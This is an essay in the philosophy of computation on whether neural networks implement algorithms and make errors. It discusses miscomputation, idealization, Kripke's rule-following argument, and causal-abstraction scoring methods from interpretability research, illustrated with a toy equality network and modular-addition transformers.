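Tucker (2018) says in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that an account of miscomputation has to explain what a system is computing, what it should be computing, and how the two can differ. He thinks that a system's internal structure determines what it computes, while what it should compute depends at least partly on external factors, such as a designer's intentions, the system's evolutionary history or its role in something larger. For example, three devices might all be supposed to output 0 when both inputs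 are 0. The first does so. The second miscomputes, because it outputs a voltage that counts as a different digit. The third outputs nothing, so it isn't computing at all and therefore doesn't miscompute.

On this account, the test network's answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) is an error, but the network also doesn't implement the circuit. It computes the ratio rule when it should compute something else. A defender of exact implementation could accept all of this, whereas on the idealization view the network implements the circuit and sometimes errs.

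Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, goes further and argues that if damage makes an AND gate behave like an OR gate, the gate now computes OR correctly. He locates the fault in the hardware rather than the computation. He would attribute the Pentium's faulty table to its designers or manufacturers. He and Tucker agree that the gate computes OR and that somebody built it to do something else. They disagree only about whether the second fact is a fact about computation.

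Tucker does leave room for the idealization view, because he assumes only for simplicity that a system always displays its dispositions. This assumption ignores cases in which something masks a disposition. A vase packed in Styrofoam is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Likewise, a network might be disposed to follow the circuit while something interferes on certain inputs. It would then implement the circuit and still make errors. We could test the vase by removing the Styrofoam, and we would need a comparable test for the network.

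### Does the mismatch shrink?

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes several reasons for using a description known to be false. In Galilean idealization, a theorist distorts the facts to make a problem manageable and expects to remove the distortion later. The name comes from arguments like Galileo's about falling bodies. He noted that the differences in their speeds shrink in thinner media and inferred that in a vacuum they would all fall equally fast. In minimalist idealization, the theorist keeps only the factors that matter to the phenomenon and does not plan to restore the rest. In the third kind, theorists use several incompatible models of one system, as weather forecasters do. The circuit and the ratio rule could be such a pair, with the circuit used to explain the network's successes and the ratio rule to predict its failures.

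Galilean idealization suggests a test, which is to identify an interfering factor without referring to the errors themselves, reduce it, and see whether the mismatch shrinks. Rounding passes easily, since Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network matches the Turing machine on longer runs as its precision increases. Limited settling time also passes in Smolensky's circuit network, on questions with one right answer, because the network violates Ohm's law less often when it has more time to settle.

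For the test network, the obvious candidate is the gap between 1 and the final weight *w*, which was 0.99 earlier. By the earlier calculation, the network gives the wrong answer on two unequal pairs when one difference is more than (1 + *w*)/(1 − *w*) times the other. The error rates below are for the same mixture of equal and random pairs as before.

| *w* | Ratio at which errors begin | Error rate | Output on (1, 0, 0, 0) |
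|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 in 58 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 1 in 600 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 19,999 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | none | 1 in 2 | 0 |

The match improves without limit as *w* approaches 1, but at *w* = 1 the network gets every input with exactly one equal pair wrong, and these inputs make up half of the trials. As the last column shows, the output that means "different" is proportional to 1 − *w*. Moving *w* closer to 1 therefore removes errors but also weakens this output, which is zero at *w* = 1.

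In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher John Norton warned that the properties of a series of systems can approach a value that the system at the limit doesn't have. The circuit is then a good approximate description of the networks with *w* just below 1, but the network with *w* = 1 is not an ideal version of them. The gap was also unlikely to be interference, because the network needs it to detect a single unequal pair.

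A better candidate is the size of the differences, which the circuit would ignore. Suppose we keep *w* at 0.99 and add the earlier layer that caps each difference at 1, but first multiply the differences by a number *k*. With *k* = 1, the cap does nothing on numbers from 0 to 1, and the error rate is still 1 in 600. With *k* = 10 it is about 1 in 2,200, and with *k* = 100 about 1 in 20,000. The output on (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.01 in all three cases. As *k* grows, the capped value of every nonzero difference approaches 1, which is what the circuit requires. No network with finite weights reaches this limit, but it can still serve as an idealization, as a perfect vacuum does in physics.

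So one series of networks leads to the circuit and the other leads to a network that always outputs "same". The first series is not enough for the test network to pass, because it depends on adding a capping layer. This layer does the job of the circuit's first two gates, turning a size into a yes or a no, which the test network has no layer to do. We could turn almost any network into the circuit by adding parts that carry out the missing steps. If a network already had a capping layer with *k* = 10, raising *k* would be a fair test, and the network would pass. The test network has no comparable part to strengthen, and we could not get the circuit by removing parts from it.

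Angela Potochnik would not require a limit. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she argues that scientists often keep false descriptions permanently because these can reveal a causal pattern, which is a regularity in how some things depend on others. Such a pattern may have exceptions and hold only over a limited range. The circuit reveals one in the test network. If we start with two equal pairs and make one of them unequal, the answer changes from "same" to "different". If we then make the other pair unequal, it changes back, unless the two differences are in a ratio of more than 199 to 1. The ratio rule predicts every answer, but it doesn't mention equality, so it explains less directly why matching two items changes the outcome. Potochnik's requirement is stronger than Dennett's compression, because the pattern has to show up when we change something.

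Geiger and colleagues recognize the same issue in their example of a near-match. They note that philosophers of science have often asked whether an approximation can explain better than a more accurate causal account. The circuit seems to be a good example of an approximation that can, for someone who wants to understand how the test network usually works.

But a departure from a good idealization isn't necessarily an error. A real gas under high pressure departs from the ideal gas law, and a feather falls more slowly through air than it would in a vacuum, but neither departure is a mistake. Even if a network passed the Galilean test, we would need something more to say that it got an answer wrong.

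### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance seems to supply what is missing. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is their actual use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and distraction. The same distinction applies to arithmetic. Someone who gets 47 × 86 wrong in their head but right on paper knows how to multiply, and the mental error is a failure to apply that knowledge. Like the capping layer, the paper is an addition, but it only stores digits, and the person still carries out every step.

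Smolensky used these terms for his circuit network, and Chaz Firestone applied them to present-day networks in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make image classifiers give absurd answers, and many researchers took this as evidence that the classifiers don't recognize objects as people do. Firestone pointed out that the human eye can't register some of these changes, so people may resist them because their eyesight is limited and not because they understand objects better. He recommended making comparisons fairer, for example by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

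Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf made a similar case for language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). They argued that a wrong answer doesn't establish a lack of competence if some auxiliary factor could have caused it. The test may make an extra demand, such as having the model say whether a sentence is grammatical, when researchers could instead compare the probabilities it assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The model may not be able to do enough computation before it has to answer. Or another mechanism in the same network may interfere with the one that would have produced the right answer. They also objected to dismissing a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently.

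An experimenter can try to vary all three of these factors. If a model adds long numbers badly when it must answer at once, but well when it can write down the carries, that is evidence that it had the procedure but not enough working space to use it. The evidence is weaker if the prompt also explains how to carry, because the prompt may have supplied the procedure. If nobody can name such a factor, calling the failure "only a performance error" makes the claim of competence untestable and therefore worthless. This argument concerns only what networks' failures could show, not how networks actually behave on unfamiliar inputs.

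This defense does not work for the test network. The network has no time limit or distractions, and it gives the same answer to (1000, 0, 1, 0) on every run, even in exact arithmetic. As far as anyone can tell by removing such limits, its competence is the ratio rule.

### Kripke's objection

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem for any attempt to infer which rule a system follows from what it is disposed to do. In its example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions.

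She might reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along, and that this disposition made it addition. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry in certain sums, then the function that fits her dispositions reproduces her errors, as the patched algorithm does. That function isn't addition, and by its standard she never makes a mistake.

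Considering only what she would say under ideal conditions, without interference, does not solve the problem. If those conditions include a brain big enough for every number, nobody knows what she would say. If they are just the conditions in which she would give the correct sum, the account has assumed that addition is her rule. The calculation with *k* had the same weakness. We could recognize that series of networks as approaching an ideal because we already had the circuit in mind. Someone who thought the network's rule was "always answer 'same'" could have offered the series with *w*, whose limit follows that rule perfectly.

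Kripke extends the argument to machines. Parts of a machine can melt or slip, and whether a movement is a malfunction depends on the program its designer intended, which isn't a property of the machine as a physical object. Dewhurst takes a similar position, pointing out that a component doesn't choose to obey a rule and only responds causally to the rest of the system. This seems right for a logic gate, and it means that "error" describes a relation between the gate and the people who made or use it.

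Geiger and colleagues mention simplicity as a possible reason to prefer the circuit to its patched rival, perhaps because simpler algorithms lead to better predictions. Kripke had already considered simplicity and rejected it as an answer to the skeptic. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the skeptic denies that there is any such fact. A researcher who only wants predictions can ignore this objection, but one who says that the network got something wrong can't, because when a simple theory fails on some inputs, we normally blame the theory.

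The issue also affects claims about representation. On the account that Geiger and colleagues use, part of a system represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent it. Causal experiments can establish the first two conditions, but the third requires a standard of correctness. If the circuit is the standard, the test network's first hidden layer correctly registers both pairs in (1000, 0, 1, 0) as unequal, and the error arises when the later layers compare the two results.

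### Where a standard could come from

The designer's intentions are enough to make a calculator's departures from its algorithm count as errors. The same is true of the test network, whose builders chose its weights to follow the circuit, so both its internal steps and its output can be checked against the design. A trained network has no such specification for its steps.

In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own. Its function emerges from training on data, and they propose to assess the data, the training process and the model together. Mistakes in the data or the training process are errors of design, such as using a measure of error that doesn't suit the network's output layer. The trained model can then make errors of prediction, where its output differs from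 the true label, and errors of justification, where it gives the right output for a bad reason. Their example of an error of justification is a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Errors of justification are the most relevant here because they concern how a network reaches its answer. But they are judged by what people want from the classifier. A designer who wants column addition can object to a network that gets its sums right by some other method. This objection is about what the network should have learned. Like Tucker's account, it does not by itself give a reason to think that the network implements column addition imperfectly.

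A standard set by people can also change while the network stays the same. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man who made paintings with Excel's drawing tools, a use nobody had planned for. On their more pragmatic account, an unplanned use is an error only if the specification explicitly rules it out. Excel's developers later promoted the technique and improved the tools. Likewise, whether the test network's 8.01 is a wrong answer depends on what its builders and users decide the network is for.

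The training objective seems a less arbitrary standard, because training set each weight through a series of adjustments that reduced a measured error. An output that increases that error is therefore wrong in a clear sense. For a network trained on numbers from 0 to 1, this includes rare failures such as the one on (0.9, 0.1, 0.503, 0.5).

The objective does much less to determine which steps are correct. The circuit gets all sixteen inputs of zeros and ones right, but so would checking whether the total is even or comparing the wrong pairs, so training on those inputs can't favor one of these methods as the correct one. Nor does the objective determine the correct output for (1000, 0, 1, 0), unless someone adds that the sixteen inputs were a sample of a wider task, which makes the standard depend on the designer again. Explanations in biology face a well-known version of this problem. Frogs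 snap at small dark moving things, which were mostly flies in the ponds where frogs evolved. Natural selection favored catching them whether the target is described as flies or as small dark moving things, so it is hard to say whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Cameron Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) tries to avoid the difficulty by looking at what a system does next. Buckner argues that theories based on evolutionary or learning history have trouble giving representations a definite content while still allowing them to be wrong. In his theory, the agent itself detects that a prediction has failed and revises its representations in response, and what a representation is about depends on where those revisions lead. Geiger and colleagues suggest how this could help with a near-match. If a larger system treats a network's wrong answer as an error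 and tends to correct it, the simple algorithm can be the ideal the network moves toward, even though the patched algorithm fits the network better at any given moment.

Of the three answers, this one suits the idealization view best, because it makes both the algorithm and the error matters of fact about the system. But many networks lack what it requires. Once its weights are fixed, a network that maps inputs to outputs has no mechanism that responds to mistakes. If we gave the test network (1000, 0, 1, 0) a million times, it would return 8.01 every time. Training does correct mistakes, but both the labels and the standard usually come from outside the network.

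Correcting the network's errors need not lead to the circuit, either. Suppose we train the test network further, changing only *w*, with a desired output of 1 for "different" and 0 for "same". Inputs like (1000, 0, 1, 0) push *w* up toward 1, while inputs like (1, 0, 0, 0) push it down because their output is too small. *w* settles at a compromise that depends on the mixture of examples. If training can change the rest of the network too, it may find something like the capping layer, though we would need an experiment to know whether it does. In that case, the circuit would be a plausible description of where the corrections lead.

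A system that checks its own work is a better candidate for this view. For example, a language model might write out a long sum, redo it a different way, detect that the results disagree, and locate the column where it dropped a carry. If its revisions regularly replace wrong sums with right ones, including for numbers longer than any in its training, then addition describes something in the system that the patched algorithm for its first attempts leaves out, because the system corrects dropped carries that are correct steps under that algorithm.

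Kripke's argument still applies to self-correction, because a tendency to correct errors is itself a disposition and can have gaps. A checker that drops the same carry as the original calculation confirms the wrong sum, just as von Neumann's restoring organ confirms a wrong majority. Buckner can reply that further checking might reveal the mistake, and sometimes it would. But if no check the system can perform would ever reveal it, self-correction gives no reason to call the answer an error, and the standard has to come from the people who built or use the system.

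## The view that implementation comes in degrees

On the view that implementation comes in degrees, one can measure how far a network implements an algorithm by counting how often the two disagree, in their internal steps as well as their answers. The count does not require deciding which disagreements are errors. Researchers usually base it on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a detailed system have the effects that a simpler model predicts for the matching interventions.

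### The exact condition

Causal abstraction compares two causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The seven variables in the circuit for the two-pair task are the four inputs and the results of the three gates. The test network has thirteen variables, one for each unit. To intervene on a model, we replace a variable's rule with a fixed value of our choice and let the rest of the model run as usual.

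An alignment map translates the network's states into the circuit's. It assigns a separate group of units to each variable in the circuit and gives a rule for converting the group's activations into a value of that variable. The translation used earlier for the test network is an alignment map. It translates the two hidden units for each pair to 1 if both are zero and to 0 otherwise. The units in the second hidden layer belong to no group.

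The map also determines which interventions match. Holding the third and fourth hidden units at 1 and 0, for example, matches holding the second gate at 0, because that is how the map reads those activations. The network implements the circuit exactly if, for every matching pair of interventions,

translation of the network's result = the circuit's result

Suppose we run both models on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the second pair is equal, but hold the circuit's second gate at 0 and the network's two corresponding units at 1 and 0. The network's output drops from 0.01 to 0, which translates to "same". The circuit's first two gates are both at 0, so its third gate also outputs "same". The condition also covers runs without interventions, so the network must produce the right outputs on those. The test network satisfies the condition on inputs of zeros and ones if we hold its hidden units only at values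 that such inputs produce.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that this relation either holds or doesn't, and that a graded version would be more useful in practice.

### From a condition to a score

In *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2019), Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern measured the distance between the translated result and the simpler model's result instead of requiring the two to be equal. *When Does a Physical System Compute?* (2014), by Horsman and colleagues, allows a similar tolerance. It represents computation as a diagram with two routes. We can let the physical system run and then translate its final state, or translate its initial state and then run the algorithm. The two results only have to agree within some margin of error.

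Each intervention gives its own distance. A single figure for all of them can be the worst case, which is the largest distance any intervention produces, or an average, which also depends on how often each intervention comes up. If the only answers are "same" and "different", one wrong answer makes the worst case as bad as it can be, so a worst-case standard is no more lenient than an exact one. The worst case is more informative when the answers are numbers, because it differs between a network whose sums are never off by more than 1 and one whose sums can be off by 1,000.

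Studies of neural networks often use an average called interchange intervention accuracy. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the state that part has when the network runs on another input, the source. Making the matching replacement in the algorithm gives a predicted answer. The score is the percentage of these swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

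The test network shows why this is worth doing. Suppose each of the four inputs in a trial is 0 or *s* with equal probability, where *s* is 1 on half the trials and 1000 on the other half. If the inputs in both pairs differ, they differ by the same amount, so the lopsided differences that cause the network's mistakes never occur, and it answers every trial correctly.

We draw two trials at random, a base and a source, and replace the base's hidden state for the first pair with the source's. The network gives the wrong answer only if the source's first pair is unequal, the base's second pair is unequal, and *s* differs between the two trials. Each condition has a probability of one half, so all three hold on one swap in eight, and the score is 87.5%. On those swaps the hidden units represent differences of 1000 and 1, as they do on (1000, 0, 1, 0). No ordinary trial here contains that combination.

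The method that compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth does much worse. On inputs of zeros and ones, if we swap either or both of its intermediate results, it gives the circuit's answer only 50% of the time. Swapping something that has no effect would give the same score, because half the time the first pair is equal in both the source and the base or unequal in both, so the right answer doesn't change. The useful part of the scale for this task therefore runs from 50% to 100%.

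The score also depends on the distribution of *s* across trials. If *s* is 1000 on only 1% of trials, the test network scores about 99.5%. If *s* takes many equally likely values, each more than 199 times the next, the score approaches 75%.

### Finding the translation in a trained network

A trained network usually spreads each piece of information over many shared units, so swapping individual units can fail even if the network follows the algorithm exactly.

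Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. It stores its inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes the two. It stores (0, 1) as 0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) as 1.28 and 0.60. Suppose we try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by swapping the first stored number in the run on (0, 1) for the one from the run on (1, 1). The stored numbers are then 1.28 and 0.94, which correspond to inputs of 0.88 and 1.32. The model outputs 1 only if the inputs add up to exactly 2, so it wrongly outputs 0. If we rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees before swapping, the two inputs are separate again and the output is correct.

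A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher decides how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, so that swapping those coordinates gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The researcher then scores the rotation on new swaps. This method found the rotation that revealed the circuit in the network trained on the two-pair task. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes the match as exact.

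Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a three-layer network that received each object as a list of four numbers and solved over 99% of the problems. Individual units generally gave the lowest scores. Rotations did much better, but their scores fell sharply in the third layer, perhaps because the network has by then combined the results for the two pairs and no longer stores them separately. The researchers also tried an algorithm that only copies the first object into an intermediate variable. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, so the search doesn't succeed with just any algorithm.

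### Maps that do the algorithm's work

The definition does not limit alignment maps to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every network that meets certain conditions matches every algorithm for its task, with a perfect score on every swap. The network must solve the task and have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of text strings is. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have, for each possible answer, some state that leads to it.

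If no information is lost, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can convert the state into what the algorithm would have computed on that input. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into a hidden state, and it can be built to produce one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that we were attributing to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, because the map requires perfect information about the network and its states.

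This result is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments about rocks and walls, because the match keeps variables separate and holds under interventions. But the result doesn't apply to the test network, which loses information in its first layer. That layer records only differences, so (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same hidden state. A circuit that compares the first number with the third needs different intermediate results for these two inputs, and no map can produce different results from identical states. The result applies more readily to transformers, because Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input, if its arithmetic is perfectly precise.

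The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map, so the researchers tried to learn some. When they used flexible nonlinear maps on the equality network, the drop in the third layer disappeared. An untrained network with random weights scored over 80%.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training. The task was to complete a sentence in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but all the models could be matched to the algorithm with a score of 100% before any training. The largest began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but its score with the most complicated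 map was close to 100% throughout.

A model with random weights does not implement this algorithm to any interesting degree. Its answers are wrong when nobody intervenes, so the definition of causal abstraction excludes it, but a score based on swaps can fail to reflect these errors. One precaution is to compare the score with the network's accuracy on ordinary runs. If the score is much higher, the map has probably learned to do part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even with linear maps.

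The theorem no longer applies if the maps must be linear, and in the largest Pythia model the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance did. But some networks store information in ways that a linear map misses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a variable of an algorithm encoded nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think the question is open. They call the problem a dilemma because researchers may miss real structure if they use strict maps but can find structure that isn't there if they use flexible ones.

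### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping along a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which units that have no effect in a normal run affect the output during the swap.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* using three hidden units. The first unit contains *x*, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it doesn't affect the output. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 2 but always contains 0. The third contains *x* and has an outgoing weight of 1, so it alone produces the output.

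Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, which amounts to describing the first two units by their sum and their difference, and swap only the sum. In the base the two units contain 1 and 0, and in the source 5 and 0. The sum must now be 5 while the difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The output is

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

which is exactly what we would expect if the sum of those two units carried the input to the output. On a normal run it doesn't.

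Makelov and colleagues proposed a test for such cases. They split the swapped direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer, called the null-space part, and a remainder. If swapping along the remainder alone has much less effect than the full swap, they classify the direction as an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, which really does the copying. Its direction also has a null-space part, because some changes that involve this unit, such as adding 2 to it while subtracting 1 from the second unit, don't affect the next layer. Without that part, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the one genuine direction in the example as an illusion.

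Wu and colleagues concluded that these cases are ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's states, not illusions. They also thought there was little evidence of the problem in real models. On a similar task with two names, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in certain layers of GPT-2 scored at most 4.2%, while the model itself was right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues took that score to mean that the search had found nothing. Atticus Geiger is listed as an author of both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

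The reply shows that the proposed test is unreliable, but not that every successful swap reveals a mechanism. In the example, deleting the first unit changes no output, and the second unit is always zero on normal runs, so it would be misleading to say that the network copies its input through their sum.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem. A network might have one direction that separates its inputs by some feature and another that controls its output. A map can link these directions even if the network never uses the first to set the second. The paper's first example is a language model in which the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are".

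For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and it has no effect on the rest of the network. The second is −0.5 for both words, since both are singular, and the network outputs "are" if it is above zero and "is" otherwise. If we again swap the sum and keep the difference, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the state changes from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". Swapping in the other direction gives (0, −1.5) and "is", and both results agree with the imaginary grammar.

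The researchers found matches like this in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gender of the subject could control the number of the verb. They also proved that linear maps can produce such matches whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along one of them, and that rotations alone can do so under stricter conditions.

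Nobody would propose that grammar as a real hypothesis, and the model's normal output contradicts it. The paper's other main case is more worrying because it involves a step many people would expect to find. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one from the ones column to the tens. If we replace that carry with the lack of a carry in 18 + 11, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 gets over 99% of such sums right. The researchers had found no carry variable in it using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map they could control the tens digit as the algorithm requires.

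The researchers found that sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction in the two coordinates, but the answer changed only along the perpendicular direction. In a genuine case, where the number of the subject controls the verb, singular and plural sentences were already in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. When the researchers deleted the two coordinates that the map matched to the carry, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. After they deleted random pairs of coordinates, it averaged 99.12%.

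This is good but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't rely on those coordinates to carry. The drop is small but larger than the 0.13-point variation among the random deletions, and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also note that the model could still encode a carry variable nonlinearly.

### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept that unrestricted maps make implementation trivial but keep their minimal definition, because even a very complicated map lets us control a network by intervening on it. For explanations that extend to new cases, they propose allowing only maps that fit how the network handles new inputs. They expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

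There is some evidence that this works. For the task with two names, Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another. The score was low, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than their order. This explains how a map can reach 100% in a network with random weights even though the score gives us no information about how that network works.

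However, new examples of the same kind aren't always a hard enough test. The false carry variable did well on sums held out of the map's training because those sums had the same separation between carrying and not carrying, and the same direction still controlled the answer. Deleting the coordinates tested whether the model would add badly without them, as it should if it uses them to carry. A map should have to predict the effects of several kinds of change, including some that were not used to choose it.

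Predictions can also fail for different reasons. If we choose the translation for the test network using only zeros and ones and then include trials with 1000, the score falls from 100% to 87.5%. The translation is still correct for every hidden state, but the circuit fails because it ignores the sizes of the differences. With the unfamiliar names, the translation failed instead.

### How high a score is enough?

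Wu and colleagues take a score of 100% to mean that the algorithm faithfully describes how the network behaves under the interventions performed, and they think a higher score justifies more confidence in using the algorithm as a stand-in for the network. They don't name a minimum score, but they give as an example of a good result scores of around 85% for a language model on a simple reasoning task, even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

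A universal minimum score would be hard to defend. The test network's 87.5% is close to the untrained network's 80%, but the first score comes from a simple map that its builders fixed in advance and the second from a flexible map trained to raise the score. The test network would pass a threshold of 85% when *s* is 1 or 1000 but fail it if *s* had ten equally likely, widely spaced values, because its score would then be 77.5%. Changing the weight of 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score to 100% when *s* is 1 or 1000, but the score is again 87.5% when *s* is 1 or 10,000.

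Another option is to compare algorithms instead of setting a minimum score. If we let the intermediate variables record the size of each difference, the ratio rule gives the test network's answer on every swap, so it scores higher than the circuit. But some patched algorithm will always score 100%, so ranking by score alone would bring back the exact view. The comparison also has to penalize complexity, in the map as well as the algorithm. Otherwise a simple algorithm could rank first even though its map contained all the complexity.

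Description length, used earlier to measure patterns in a network's answers, can supply this penalty if we add up the bits for the algorithm, the map and the exceptions. At a score of 87.5%, listing the circuit's exceptions takes about 0.54 bits per swap. The 60-bit clause that predicts the test network's errors therefore shortens the total description after about 110 swaps. On ordinary runs of the same trials it never would, because there are no errors to predict. A map that looks up the answer for each input saves no bits, since it grows as fast as the record it is supposed to shorten. Description length is a more principled standard than a fixed percentage, although the result still depends on the description language and on which swaps we include.

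The purpose of the description can also set the threshold. Someone who plans to correct a network's answers by editing its internal state can work out how many failed edits they can tolerate. A psychologist who wants to know why a network usually succeeds may accept a lower score. These thresholds are reasonable, but they only mark when the algorithm is good enough to use, and two people with different purposes can set different ones for the same network.

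Even without a threshold, whether one network implements a circuit to a higher degree than another can depend on which inputs matter. A defender of degrees might reply that no threshold is necessary, since we call some people bald without having agreed on a number of hairs, and we can say that one person is balder than another. But the number of hairs is a single quantity, while the match between a network and an algorithm can vary with the inputs. For example, a second network could cap each difference at 1 but have a final weight of 0.9, so that it tolerates ratios only up to 19. When *s* is 1 or 1000, this network scores 100% and the test network scores 87.5%. When *s* is 0.01 or 1, the scores are reversed.

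## Are the errors noise around one algorithm or the product of another mechanism?

A score such as 87.5% doesn't show why a network and an algorithm disagree. The network might follow the algorithm and sometimes slip, or it might follow a different procedure that usually gives the same answer. Treating the algorithm as an idealization or a real pattern requires that it explain the network's successes, while something else explains the failures. Critics reply that one different mechanism may explain both, which would leave the algorithm with nothing to explain. The test network supports the critics' view, since the ratio rule gives all of its answers, right and wrong.

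### Which inputs should fail

Suppose someone doing column addition forgets to carry one time in a hundred. The steps of the algorithm determine which sums she can get wrong and by how much. She gets 999 + 1 wrong about 3% of the time, because it has three carries, and her wrong answers are too small by 10, 100 or 1,000. She never makes this mistake on 444 + 111, which has no carries. If she concentrates harder, she makes fewer mistakes.

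If the network uses a different mechanism, its errors should not be explainable as errors in the algorithm's steps. The test network's failure on (1000, 0, 1, 0) is an example, and more precise arithmetic doesn't prevent it. Damaging one part of such a mechanism should also cause failures on the inputs that the part handles.

The prediction about damage matters because some trained networks make almost no errors. Researchers can remove a part and see which inputs fail.

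### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with a modulus of 12. The textbook method is to add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total is at least that large.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task with a modulus of 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested on the rest. Their main network has a single layer and learned to get nearly all the test pairs right, but not by the textbook method. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using two identities from trigonometry:

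cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

On a 12-hour clock, 10 o'clock is at 300° and 3 o'clock is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Here 1 o'clock scores 1, its neighbors score 0.87, and 7 o'clock scores −1.

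With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a slight imprecision could change the answer. The trained network has five circles, which makes such an error much less likely. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the respective circles. These step sizes are the network's frequencies. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

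The trigonometry is exact, but the network only approximates it. A weighted sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in its output scores. To test whether the remainder mattered, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the output scores except the components at the five frequencies. The loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answers, fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. They also removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the rotation, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The loss then rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that guesses at random.

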